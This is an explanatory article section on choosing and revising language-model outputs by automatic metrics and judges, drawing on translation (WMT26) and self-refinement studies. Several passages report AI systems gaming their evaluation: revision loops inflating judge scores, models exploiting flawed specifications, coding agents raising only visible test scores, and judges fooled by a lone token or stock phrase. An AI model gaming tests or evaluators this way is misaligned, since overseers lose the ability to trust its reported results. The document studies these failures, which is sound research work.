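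This case is weaker evidence about selecting translations by metric than it first appears, because the organisers' summary of each system lists fine-tuning and preference tuning for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but neither MBR decoding nor QE reranking. If optimising for metrics inflated its scores, it probably did so during training. The summary also lists elaborate data preparation, a category that includes filtering training texts with a QE model or an LLM judge, but doesn't specify which technique the team used. A team can therefore use a metric to select training data, which a check for reranking alone would miss.

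The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would evaluate. For each language pair, they picked about 18 systems, starting with the eight highest-ranked open ones. Human annotators might therefore never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems, except perhaps obvious outliers, instead of dropping those with low automatic scores.

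### Fluent text in the wrong language

Selecting translations by a metric can also reveal errors that the metric fails to penalise. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding with COMET to look for such errors. Given enough candidates, this method selected translations with incorrect numbers and untranslated copies of the source text. Tests on ordinary translations may miss these weaknesses because few ordinary translations contain such errors.

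Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem by accident in *In the Blind*. WMT26 had no human reference translations for ten of its language pairs. The researchers tried to build substitutes for those pairs, and for six others, by choosing the best machine translation of each document. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open translation models, produced up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents, and three QE models scored them. The first selection method ranked each document's translations separately on MetricX and CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank.

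A language identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as written in the wrong language. For English to Kazakh, it flagged 54 of 198 documents, 51 of them as Russian. For English to Belarusian, it flagged 63 of 198, mostly as Ukrainian. The program mistakenly flagged nine of the 154 because it confused Indonesian with Malay, so about 145 documents were actually in the wrong language.

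In one case, EuroLLM, an open model, translated the transcript of a telephone scene from an old film into fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. MetricX gave this version an error score of 1.65, better than the 2.58 it gave Gemini's correct Kazakh translation. The Russian version also scored best of all the candidates on the other two QE models, so an ensemble of the three would have chosen it however they were weighted.

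QE models can make this error because they compare the meaning of two texts, and a good Russian translation can preserve the meaning of an English sentence even when Russian is the wrong target language. Each affected target language had a neighbouring language with far more training data, which a model could write more fluently. The WMT25 organisers knew of the problem, so they named the target language in the instructions to their LLM judges.

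They had also tested whether CometKiwi rewards copying the source and found no sign that it does. Human references scored 0.55 on average and copies only 0.23, and mixing copied text into a reference lowered its score. But such a test measures only the average effect of a fault the researchers already had in mind. Kanojia and colleagues' selector needed just one high-scoring candidate per document, and the fault was text in a third language rather than a copy of the source.

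Choosing by agreement among candidates only partly solved the problem. From the three best-ranked versions of each document, the researchers kept the one most similar to the other two, as in MBR decoding. This reduced the number of flagged documents from 154 to 87. When two of the three versions were in Russian, their similarity to each other favoured choosing a Russian one. Having GPT-5.5 edit the selected translations reduced the flags to 19, of which 18 were the identifier's mistakes with Indonesian. But GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents, although fewer than 5% had the error it was meant to correct.

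### A penalty that the score alone would not justify

The researchers then changed the selection itself. For each document, they converted the MetricX scores to standard deviations above or below the average candidate, with higher meaning better. If the identifier assigned a candidate to the wrong language, they subtracted three times the identifier's confidence:

```
final score = standardised MetricX score − 3 × confidence
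```

The penalty was subtracted only from candidates flagged as the wrong language. In the telephone scene, the Russian version scored 0.82 before the penalty and the Kazakh version 0.71. The identifier labelled the first as Russian with full confidence, so the penalty lowered its score to −2.18 and the Kazakh version was selected. Across all documents, 162 of those selected without a penalty were flagged. That number fell to 18 with a multiplier of 0.5, to 5 with a multiplier of 2, and to zero with a multiplier of 3.

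The penalty worsened the average MetricX score by about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 25. A developer who looked only at that average might have removed the penalty to improve it, which would have brought back 162 flagged documents.

The count of zero may be too low, because the same program applied the penalty and counted the remaining errors, so it would miss any wrong-language text it failed to recognise. It also pushed correct Indonesian translations down the ranking. The later human evaluation gives independent support. Compared with the average of six strong WMT26 systems on the same passages, the selected translations scored 1.2 points lower for Armenian and 3.1 points lower for Kazakh, two of the languages where the problem had been worst. Both gaps were smaller than the overall gap of 5.9 points. The gap for Belarusian was 9.0 points, so getting the language right did not guarantee a good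 translation.

### Can metrics tell the best candidates apart?

Removing wrong-language text left the harder job of choosing among usable translations. Over the full set of candidates, the three QE models' scores had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. Much of this correlation came from the difference between other candidates and broken output, such as text in the wrong script or English notes in place of a translation.

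To test the metrics on good translations, Kanojia and colleagues used human scores from WMT25. They took the translation that annotators had rated highest for each paragraph, 1,409 translations in all, and compared the human and automatic scores. MetricX correlated with the human scores at 0.50, xCOMET at 0.17 and CometKiwi at 0.07. Correlations usually fall when all the items are good, because the scores vary less, but xCOMET and CometKiwi scores had almost no relationship with the human scores.

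These correlations compare translations of different paragraphs, but selection requires choosing between translations of the same paragraph. Given two such translations, all three metrics matched the annotators' preference only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Annotators also disagree with one another, so even a perfect metric would score well below 100%. Still, agreement this weak helps only when averaged over many choices.

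xCOMET also marks the errors it finds, and those marks were even less reliable. It flagged about nine times as many errors per paragraph as the human annotators. On the translations in which people had marked at least one error, only a fifth of xCOMET's flags overlapped a human mark. A loop that kept regenerating until xCOMET found nothing would mostly be reacting to false alarms.

The same data show that a threshold chosen for one language pair can be useless for another. Among the highest-rated translations of each paragraph, the average MetricX error score was 3.98 for Czech to German and 8.26 for English to Estonian, though annotators rated both sets highly, at 98.7 and 88.9 out of 100. A loop that accepted only scores below 5 would pass the average Czech-to-German translation in this group but regenerate the average Estonian one.

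After these checks, the researchers used MetricX alone for the main selection and xCOMET's most serious error marks only to break near-ties. Adding the other two metrics had not improved agreement with the human ranking of systems. This is consistent with Kovacs and colleagues' success with ensembles, because an extra metric helps only if it adds information about quality, and these two added little.

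### What human judges made of the selection

Kanojia and colleagues entered their chosen translations in WMT26 as if they came from a single translation system, so annotators scored them alongside the other systems' translations. They averaged 75.8 out of 100 over 7,666 passages, ranking thirteenth of 44 systems. Averaging within each document first lowered the score to 67.4 and the rank to twentieth, because that method gives more weight to spoken texts, on which the chosen translations did worst.

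The average combines two very different results. When the selector chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the text scored 81.4, close to the strongest systems. Translations it chose from open translation models scored 65.2, between 14 and 17 points behind six strong systems on the same passages. The second group of passages was not harder to translate, since the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that annotators evaluated separately scored 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second.

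Over both groups, the selected translations averaged 75.9, compared with about 82.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, even though the selector could choose from up to 26 versions of each document, including some from Gemini.

Most of the loss came from two open models that MetricX overrated:

| Model that wrote the selected text | Documents | Average MetricX error, all of the model's candidates (lower is better) | Human score, selected documents |
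|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 564 | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 578 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 506 | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 377 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 122 | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya-Expanse | 89 | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 13.03 | 62.6 |

The human scores cover different documents for each model, so they don't rank the models exactly. But the gap of about 25 points between the first two rows is too large to dismiss, especially as Gemini's steady results show that document difficulty doesn't explain it. MetricX correctly identified many poor candidates from the last three models, but it failed to separate two specialised translation models from two much stronger general ones.

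Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some candidate systems on the same families of metrics later used to select translations. They do not test whether this explains the high scores of TranslateGemma and HY-MT. Another possible cause is that the QE models scored spoken documents one utterance at a time, while annotators judged each document as a whole and could see the original video. A translation in which every line is plausible but the conversation makes no sense could score well on the metric but poorly with annotators. On spoken documents, the translations chosen from open models trailed the strong systems by 24 to 26 points, which is consistent with this explanation, but the study doesn't isolate this cause either.

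This result looks very different from Tan and colleagues' large gains for Japanese, but the two studies selected from different kinds of candidates. Tan and colleagues compared random samples from a single model, many of them poor, so a metric could help just by rejecting the worst. Kanojia and colleagues chose between models, two of which nearly always translated well, so a wrong choice could replace an excellent translation with a mediocre one. A metric's bias towards one model's style could also affect hundreds of documents in the same way. A regeneration loop that retries with one model is closer to Tan and colleagues' setup, while a loop that passes the request to a second, cheaper model and keeps the higher-scoring output is closer to Kanojia and colleagues'.

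### How well do automatic and human rankings agree at WMT26?

Despite these faults, the selected translations worked well for ranking other systems. Kanojia and colleagues scored WMT26 systems by their chrF overlap with the selected translations and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Over all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, τ was 0.63, so the two rankings ordered about four in five pairs of systems the same way.

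The researchers compared the two kinds of reference on 1,363 passages that a person had translated from scratch. Ranking 30 systems against the machine-selected texts gave a τ of 0.83, and ranking them against the human translations gave 0.82. A metric can therefore rank systems well even though its choice for any single document is little better than chance.

GPT-5.5 was an exception. It had the highest chrF score of all the systems, but human annotators ranked it eighth. It had also written 23% of the selected texts, so chrF was partly comparing GPT-5.5's output with its own writing.

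## What changes when the model is shown its score or a critique?

Feedback can help a model fix a fault that it would probably repeat in a fresh attempt. It also lets the model adapt to the metric, so the score can rise without the output improving. Specific feedback from a reliable source helps most. A model that criticises its own work without new information usually gains little.

A blind loop can only choose among answers that the model writes without feedback. If a model would write a certain answer once in 10,000 attempts, a loop capped at 16 attempts returns it at most 0.16% of the time. Feedback removes this limit, because a critique that describes the answer can lead the model to write it on the next attempt. That answer might be an unusually clear explanation or a string of phrases that the judge overrates.

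*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes between selecting outputs from an unchanged generator and adapting the generator to an unchanged evaluator, which can happen through training or through text. The length of the text is a poor guide to its effect, since one line can change a model's behaviour much more than a long addition. It also matters how long the text stays in use, because a misleading critique in one conversation spoils one answer, while a misleading instruction saved in a shared prompt affects every later request.

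### Self-Refine and the case for feedback

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the revision loop in *Self-Refine*. One model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, up to four times, with the earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt. In one example, a user says they are interested in table tennis, and the model replies that it is a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then criticises its reply for giving no information about the game. In its revision, it mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before.

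The loop helped GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on six of seven tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Averaged over the three models, the score on this task rose by 11 points in the first round, 6 in the second and 3 in the third.

Madaan and colleagues found that specific critiques worked better than vague ones. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. The difference was much smaller when the task was to make code faster, with scores of 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. They also examined 35 cases in which revision failed. In 33% the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested the wrong fix. The model mishandled a good critique in only 6%.

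Some of the gain came from telling the model what the task required. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the test with the 30 concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they added the requirements from the feedback to the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Adding the rubric to the original request is therefore worth trying before building a loop to supply it later.

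### What can a critique convey that a score can't?

Suppose a judge checks an answer against ten yes-or-no criteria and reports a score of 7. The three failed criteria could be any of 120 combinations, and the score doesn't show which. A critique that lists the failed criteria gives the model that information.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-4.1 checked every answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed for two of the 34 models tested, both since superseded.

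| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, checklist shown | Fifth answer, unmet items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Gemini improved more than twice as much from seeing the criteria as it did from then being told which items it had missed. When Lee and colleagues named only half the checklist items, models fixed those and made little progress on the rest. This is good for a developer whose rubric is complete, but if the rubric leaves out something important, the model will probably leave it out too.

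The high scores show that models can follow a checklist, but not necessarily that their answers got better, because the same checklist and judge guided the revisions and graded them. Experts with doctorates considered 96% of a sample of the items appropriate, so the checklists do reflect quality to some extent. But the researchers derived most of the items from reference answers, so an unmet item may also have revealed part of the solution, and few live systems have feedback that good.

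Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, compared critiques with plain preferences and had different people judge the result. At Microsoft, they collected 3,853 critiques of financial briefs from 411 finance professionals. A language model then revised the briefs using either the written critiques or only the professionals' votes between versions, from which it had to infer their reasons.

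In a blind comparison, 100 other professionals rated the vote-based and critique-based revisions about equally overall, and both above the original versions that had won the most votes. Written critiques led to more improvements based on knowledge of finance, while votes were better for finding and removing irrelevant material. Votes alone were apparently enough for the model to identify off-topic passages, but missing content had to come from an expert. Most of the gains were in the weaker briefs.

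### Two recent systems that turn scores into instructions

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give feedback specific to each answer. The first model writes a rubric for each answer, with about eight criteria. The second takes one criterion at a time and produces a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. The suggested edit might be to insert a step that applies a constraint the answer ignored. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and the team kept only those on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score.

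The rewritten answer scored higher than the original in 73.2% of cases, the same in 20.1% and lower in 6.7%. GPT-5 supplied the guidance for the rewrite and also scored the result, using the same criterion for both. Human raters compared only the rubrics. Most of the questions came from mathematics and reasoning datasets, but the study's main measures don't include how many wrong final answers became right.

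Models without CriticGen's special training came close to its result on the same test. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for one version of CriticGen, improved 69.5% of answers. Ministral 3 14B improved 73.8%, slightly more than CriticGen.

A second comparison gives better evidence that a critique helps. Using a smaller version, Du and colleagues trained one model to write a reason and a suggestion before the new answer, and another to write only the new answer. The first improved 73.5% of answers and the second 62.4%. But models trained with only the reason or only the suggestion did no better than the second model, which is hard to explain if each part helps on its own.

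RAIL Guard scores outputs from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency, and revises those with an overall score below 7. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own system on 426 failed outputs from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared three methods, each with up to three attempts. GPT-5.2 separately scored usefulness from 1 to 5, and the failed outputs averaged 4.70.

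| Method | Reached the threshold | Mean final score | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts without feedback | 49.1% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Same model with feedback | 60.3% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model with feedback | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of feedback better than the comparison Verma and colleagues emphasise. Their comparison, 96.9% against 49.1%, also changes the writer. In the first two rows, about 48 more outputs reached the threshold with feedback, but the mean score was no higher. Either many of the extra passes barely reached 7, or the outputs that still failed ended up with lower scores. The researchers attributed 21 failures to revision making the output worse.

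The evaluator that wrote the feedback also decided which outputs passed, and no people rated the results. The only outside check is the usefulness scores, which did not clearly differ between making fresh attempts and giving the same model feedback. When a separate model did the rewriting, usefulness fell by 22% while the guiding score rose, which fits Goodhart's law. But that model may also have been a weaker or more cautious writer.

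### Can a model correct itself without new information?

In mathematics, Self-Refine gained at most 0.2 percentage points with any of its three models. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. A model can miss a wrong step in its own reasoning when the reasoning looks consistent, and so leave the error uncorrected.

Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to check its reasoning could lower its accuracy. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions often seemed somewhat relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards a wrong answer.

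Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on the mathematics problems and 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Stopping at a correct answer prevents the model from changing it to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, the model can also rule out its last choice when it is asked to try again.

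The wording of the prompt had a large effect. One round of checking cut Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt, but only to 58.0% with another. With its best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lost half a percentage point after two rounds, or one question out of 200. For the stronger models, these results are better evidence that self-correction doesn't help than that it does serious harm.

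*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) was more favourable, arguing that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero. It tested four models on six datasets and gave no error bars. Zero temperature can't be sufficient, because Huang and colleagues used it for Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo and self-correction still didn't work, so the dispute is mainly about prompts.

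Newer models can correct some mistakes while they are still writing. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that the models often recovered within the same response, even without special training in reasoning. That may leave fewer errors for a second pass to find, since the model has already missed the ones that remain.

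RefineBench supports this explanation. Without feedback, GPT-5 improved by only 1.7 percentage points over five answers, and DeepSeek-R1 didn't improve. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 70% shorter after its first answer, and in one example from the paper it mostly confirmed what it had already written. However, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law without feedback, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to competition mathematics problems.

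Asking a model to improve its output can itself make the output worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code. The same model then compared its code with the picture, gave a score and a list of errors, and revised the code seven times. Kim measured the results with a formula that compares the code with a correct version, which the loop did not use.

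On 476 tables from financial reports, revision lowered the average similarity to the correct version from 0.792 to 0.772, making 42% of the tables worse and 24% better. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average hardly changed. Some of the losses may reflect differences in convention, such as whether a currency symbol gets its own column, but revision did not help.

Kim repeated the loop on 99 tables with only a general instruction to improve, and the average loss was practically the same as with critiques, so the critiques were not the main cause. Similarly, in the trial of medical summaries by Seethakantha and colleagues, revision without an error detector added unsupported statements about medication. Telling the model to preserve the table's structure reduced the worst losses but brought no improvement.

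Some of the seven revisions were better than the first attempt, but the judge didn't reliably score them higher. It gave equal scores to 37–49% of pairs of different versions. On the financial tables, always choosing the best version would have gained 0.019 over the first attempt, whereas choosing the version the judge scored highest lost 0.006, even when ties went to the earliest version.

### When the judge's ratings rise and people's don't

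Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a model's ratings of essays with people's ratings over five rounds of revision. They used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. In each round, one copy of the model gave written advice and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote the essay. Three human raters also scored each essay using the same rubric, and no rater saw more than one version of the same essay.

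With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Once revision began, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones. In the last round the human scores fell, while the judge's stayed high. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time without the conversation, scored close to the human raters. The inflation therefore came from the revision loop and not simply from using a language model as a judge.

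One printed run shows the kind of change that can earn a higher score. The student's essay about leading a choral speaking team ended with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge asked for deeper reflection, so the model added two general sentences about trust and leadership after the joke. The judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round the model returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the score for depth to 8 and the score for details from 9 to 7. The model then added even more about leadership and cut the joke, and this version scored 9 for style, compared with 5 for the original.

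The human raters and the judge agreed most on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores either levelled off after one revision or fell later. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model.

To test this explanation, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds each copy of the model could see. When both copies saw the same number, the judge's scores rose clearly above the human scores, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one copy saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This fits the explanation, but with only 23 starting essays, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that there was no gap.

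The effect was smaller with GPT-4. Its judge also gave scores that were too high, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the study shows that this kind of failure can happen but doesn't show how common it is today.

Other work found that models can learn to exploit a task within a conversation. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study, led by a different Pan, in which repeatedly revising tweets to make them more engaging also made them more toxic. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's early o1 models sometimes gamed a task's specification after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts, even though they hadn't been trained to do so. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models given a deliberately flawed specification exploited the flaw in 50% to 70% of tests. When asked to criticise their own output and then rewrite the specification,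 the models usually removed the flaw.

More recent coding agents also raise the visible score without improving the real task. In an earlier version of their work on *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had agents repeatedly improve programs using the results of running them. The agents raised only the visible score in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, which covers programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. These percentages include both runs where the agent exploited the test and runs where it just made a change that worked nowhere else.

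### Which weaknesses can a revising model exploit?

A fresh attempt made without feedback benefits from a judge's bias only by chance, but a model that reads the judge's comments can move its output towards what that bias favours in every round, even without deliberate cheating.

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that answers grew wordier when a model kept refining them with nothing to reject bad revisions. The ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Ling and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known biases of LLM judges, and a judge with this bias would keep accepting the wordier versions. GPT-4's preference for the longer revised answers in ProMiSe may be an example of this bias.

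Judges can also give higher scores to outputs that use certain terms. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote the instructions for another that reviewed contracts. A judge checked whether the reviewer's explanations matched those of human experts. The rewritten instructions came to require that every explanation open with a standard passage full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no more precise at finding faults in contracts. The test sets were small, but a rise this large with no gain in precision is hard to attribute to chance.

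A judge can miss serious defects in code that looks polished. In the same report, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, although the program would run out of memory under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and the judge approvingly described its error handling as defensive. A model that revised its code using this feedback might add more of the same defects.

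*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges could accept an answer consisting only of a symbol or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, even when they had the correct answer for comparison. The problem affected both open models and leading commercial ones. Further training on such examples made the judges more robust.

The evidence that judges prefer their own style is more mixed. Pan and colleagues cite one study that found only limited signs of this preference in chatbots, and another in which models favoured machine-written answers over human-written ones more than human evaluators did. Their own experiment always used the same model as writer and judge, so it can't show whether a different judge would have avoided the score inflation.

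The critique may also misrepresent why the judge gave its score. If the judge has to give its score first, it may then write reasons to fit the score. Wahi had the judge give its reasons first, without changing the rubric, and the number of code collections on which it exactly matched the reference score rose from 23 to 28 of 54. Human experts had scored only 15 of these collections, and a model tuned to their scores had rated the rest, so the result is suggestive at best.

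### Should a loop revise or start again?

A fair comparison between revising an answer and generating fresh ones gives both methods the same amount of computation, but few studies do this. Madaan and colleagues found that people preferred one refined answer to all four fresh ones. But four rounds of criticism and revision take up to nine model calls, including the first draft, while four fresh answers take four. The fresh answers were also generated without a critique that restated what the task required.

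Huang and colleagues tested a debate, in which copies of a model criticised one another's answers, against a majority vote among independent answers on mathematics problems, using the same number of responses for each. With six responses, the debate got 83.2% of the problems right and the vote 85.3%. With nine, the debate got 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. The critiques added no outside information, and independent answers gave the vote more chances to cancel out mistakes.

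RAIL Guard compared fresh attempts with feedback to the same model, allowing each method up to three attempts. Feedback did better, as judged by the paper's own evaluator. The advantage varied by task. In code generation, where few fresh attempts passed, feedback raised the share that reached the threshold from 33.1% to 46.9%. In customer support, both methods reached 95.5%.

The choice between giving the model a critique and regenerating without one depends on whether the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a support assistant leaves out the refund deadline in 95 of every 100 drafts. Regenerating without a critique takes 20 attempts on average to produce a draft that includes it, while a critique that names the omission may reduce that to one. If the assistant instead miscalculates the refund in half its drafts, regenerating without a critique takes only two attempts on average.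 Criticising the calculation is worthwhile only if the critic can find the error more reliably than the assistant can avoid it.

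## At what point does further selection make outputs worse?

Further selection makes outputs worse once higher scores no longer correspond to higher quality among the selected outputs. With some metrics this never happens, while with others it happens from the second attempt. Researchers have studied this mostly in best-of-n sampling, usually with a second reward model judging quality instead of humans.

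### An overstated gain and a real loss

Selection can still improve answers when the score rises faster than their quality. In the earlier bell-curve example, a stricter threshold gave users better answers, although the score overstated the improvement. In overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while quality falls, so users would be better off with weaker selection.

Further selection can make outputs worse even if the metric is right about most of them. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with an invented metric whose score is an output's rank x, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. True quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), so the metric ranks the bottom 92% of outputs correctly but the top 8% in reverse order. If the best output has a quality of 100, quality rises from almost 0 at the 50th percentile to 47 at the 80th and 100 at the 92nd, then drops to 30 at the 99th and 0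 at the very top.

| Candidates (n) | Mean score of the selected output | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 32.4 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 67.9 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 43.5 |
| 156 | 0.994 | 18.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.3 |

Up to about 12 candidates, selection mainly avoids low-scoring outputs, which are bad. After that, it increasingly replaces good outputs with overrated ones that have the highest scores. The highest-scoring of 156 outputs is no better than the first output the model writes, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is much worse. The score rises at every step, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

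### How Gao and colleagues measured the turning point

Measuring such a curve would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. A version of GPT-3 then wrote n answers to each instruction, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick.

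The proxy's score kept rising with n, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

```
gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)
```

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further selection counteracts that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000, and its predictions held.

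The decline on this curve is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 100 candidates, it would not fall back to its starting level until about five million. In the invented example, 156 candidates were enough to lose the whole gain, so the speed of the decline depends on the metric.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

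The size of the model generating the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that using a larger model doesn't change the point at which further selection lowers the gold score.

A gold model can't show where its scores differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. If labellers reward answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will too, and its score may keep rising after real quality has started to fall. The gold and proxy models were also both versions of GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that the experiment couldn't detect. The true turning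 point may therefore come earlier than the measured one.

### Newer tests, including one with real answers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach with any number of candidates. This peak rose very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, achieving the same improvement again would take a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and would reduce that total to 150 million.

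Their theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would support selecting from roughly ten times as many candidates.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, needed no gold model because they used problems with checkable answers. They used reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, in mathematics and programming.

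Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses each follow a bell curve. With few candidates, the group with the higher average usually wins. With many, the group with the wider spread wins, because it produces more extreme scores. A metric that gives correct responses higher scores on average can therefore end up choosing wrong ones. The wrong responses catch up at roughly

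```
n* = exp[ (mean_correct − mean_wrong)² / (2 × (sd_wrong − sd_correct)²) ]
```

where sd is the standard deviation. If correct responses score one point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.4 for wrong responses, n* is about 23. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. Such a small difference in spread moves the turning point so far that nobody could guess it from a metric's average accuracy.

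In the real data, correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. As n grew, accuracy rose more slowly than it would with a perfect metric, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n. The selected answers were wrong more often, so errors in a gold model can't explain these declines.

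### Is there always exactly one turning point?

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any selection method with an adjustable strength, such as n, where increasing the strength raises both the mean score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some strength, true quality is lower than it was at that strength, even though the score and divergence keep rising. They call that strength the hacking threshold, which is separate from the score a loop requires.

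They then present a theorem under the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Its main condition is that the higher an output's score, the more its probability grows when selection strengthens, which is true of best-of-n. True quality must also have upper and lower limits. The theorem then concludes that mean quality either moves in one direction as selection strengthens or turns exactly once. That allows four patterns:

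- steady improvement
- improvement followed by decline, which is reward hacking
- decline followed by improvement, which they call reward grokking
- decline from the start

The title is stronger than the theorem, since a metric that shows steady improvement never produces reward hacking.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose outputs are good if their scores lie between the 37th and 90th percentiles, or between the 99.90th and 99.99th, and bad otherwise. This satisfies the theorem's conditions, but the chance of returning a good output is 68% for best-of-3, 9% for best-of-100, 69% for best-of-3,000 and 5% for best-of-30,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strength of selection. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible for many metrics,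 but a developer who finds a peak at three candidates hasn't ruled out another peak at a larger number.

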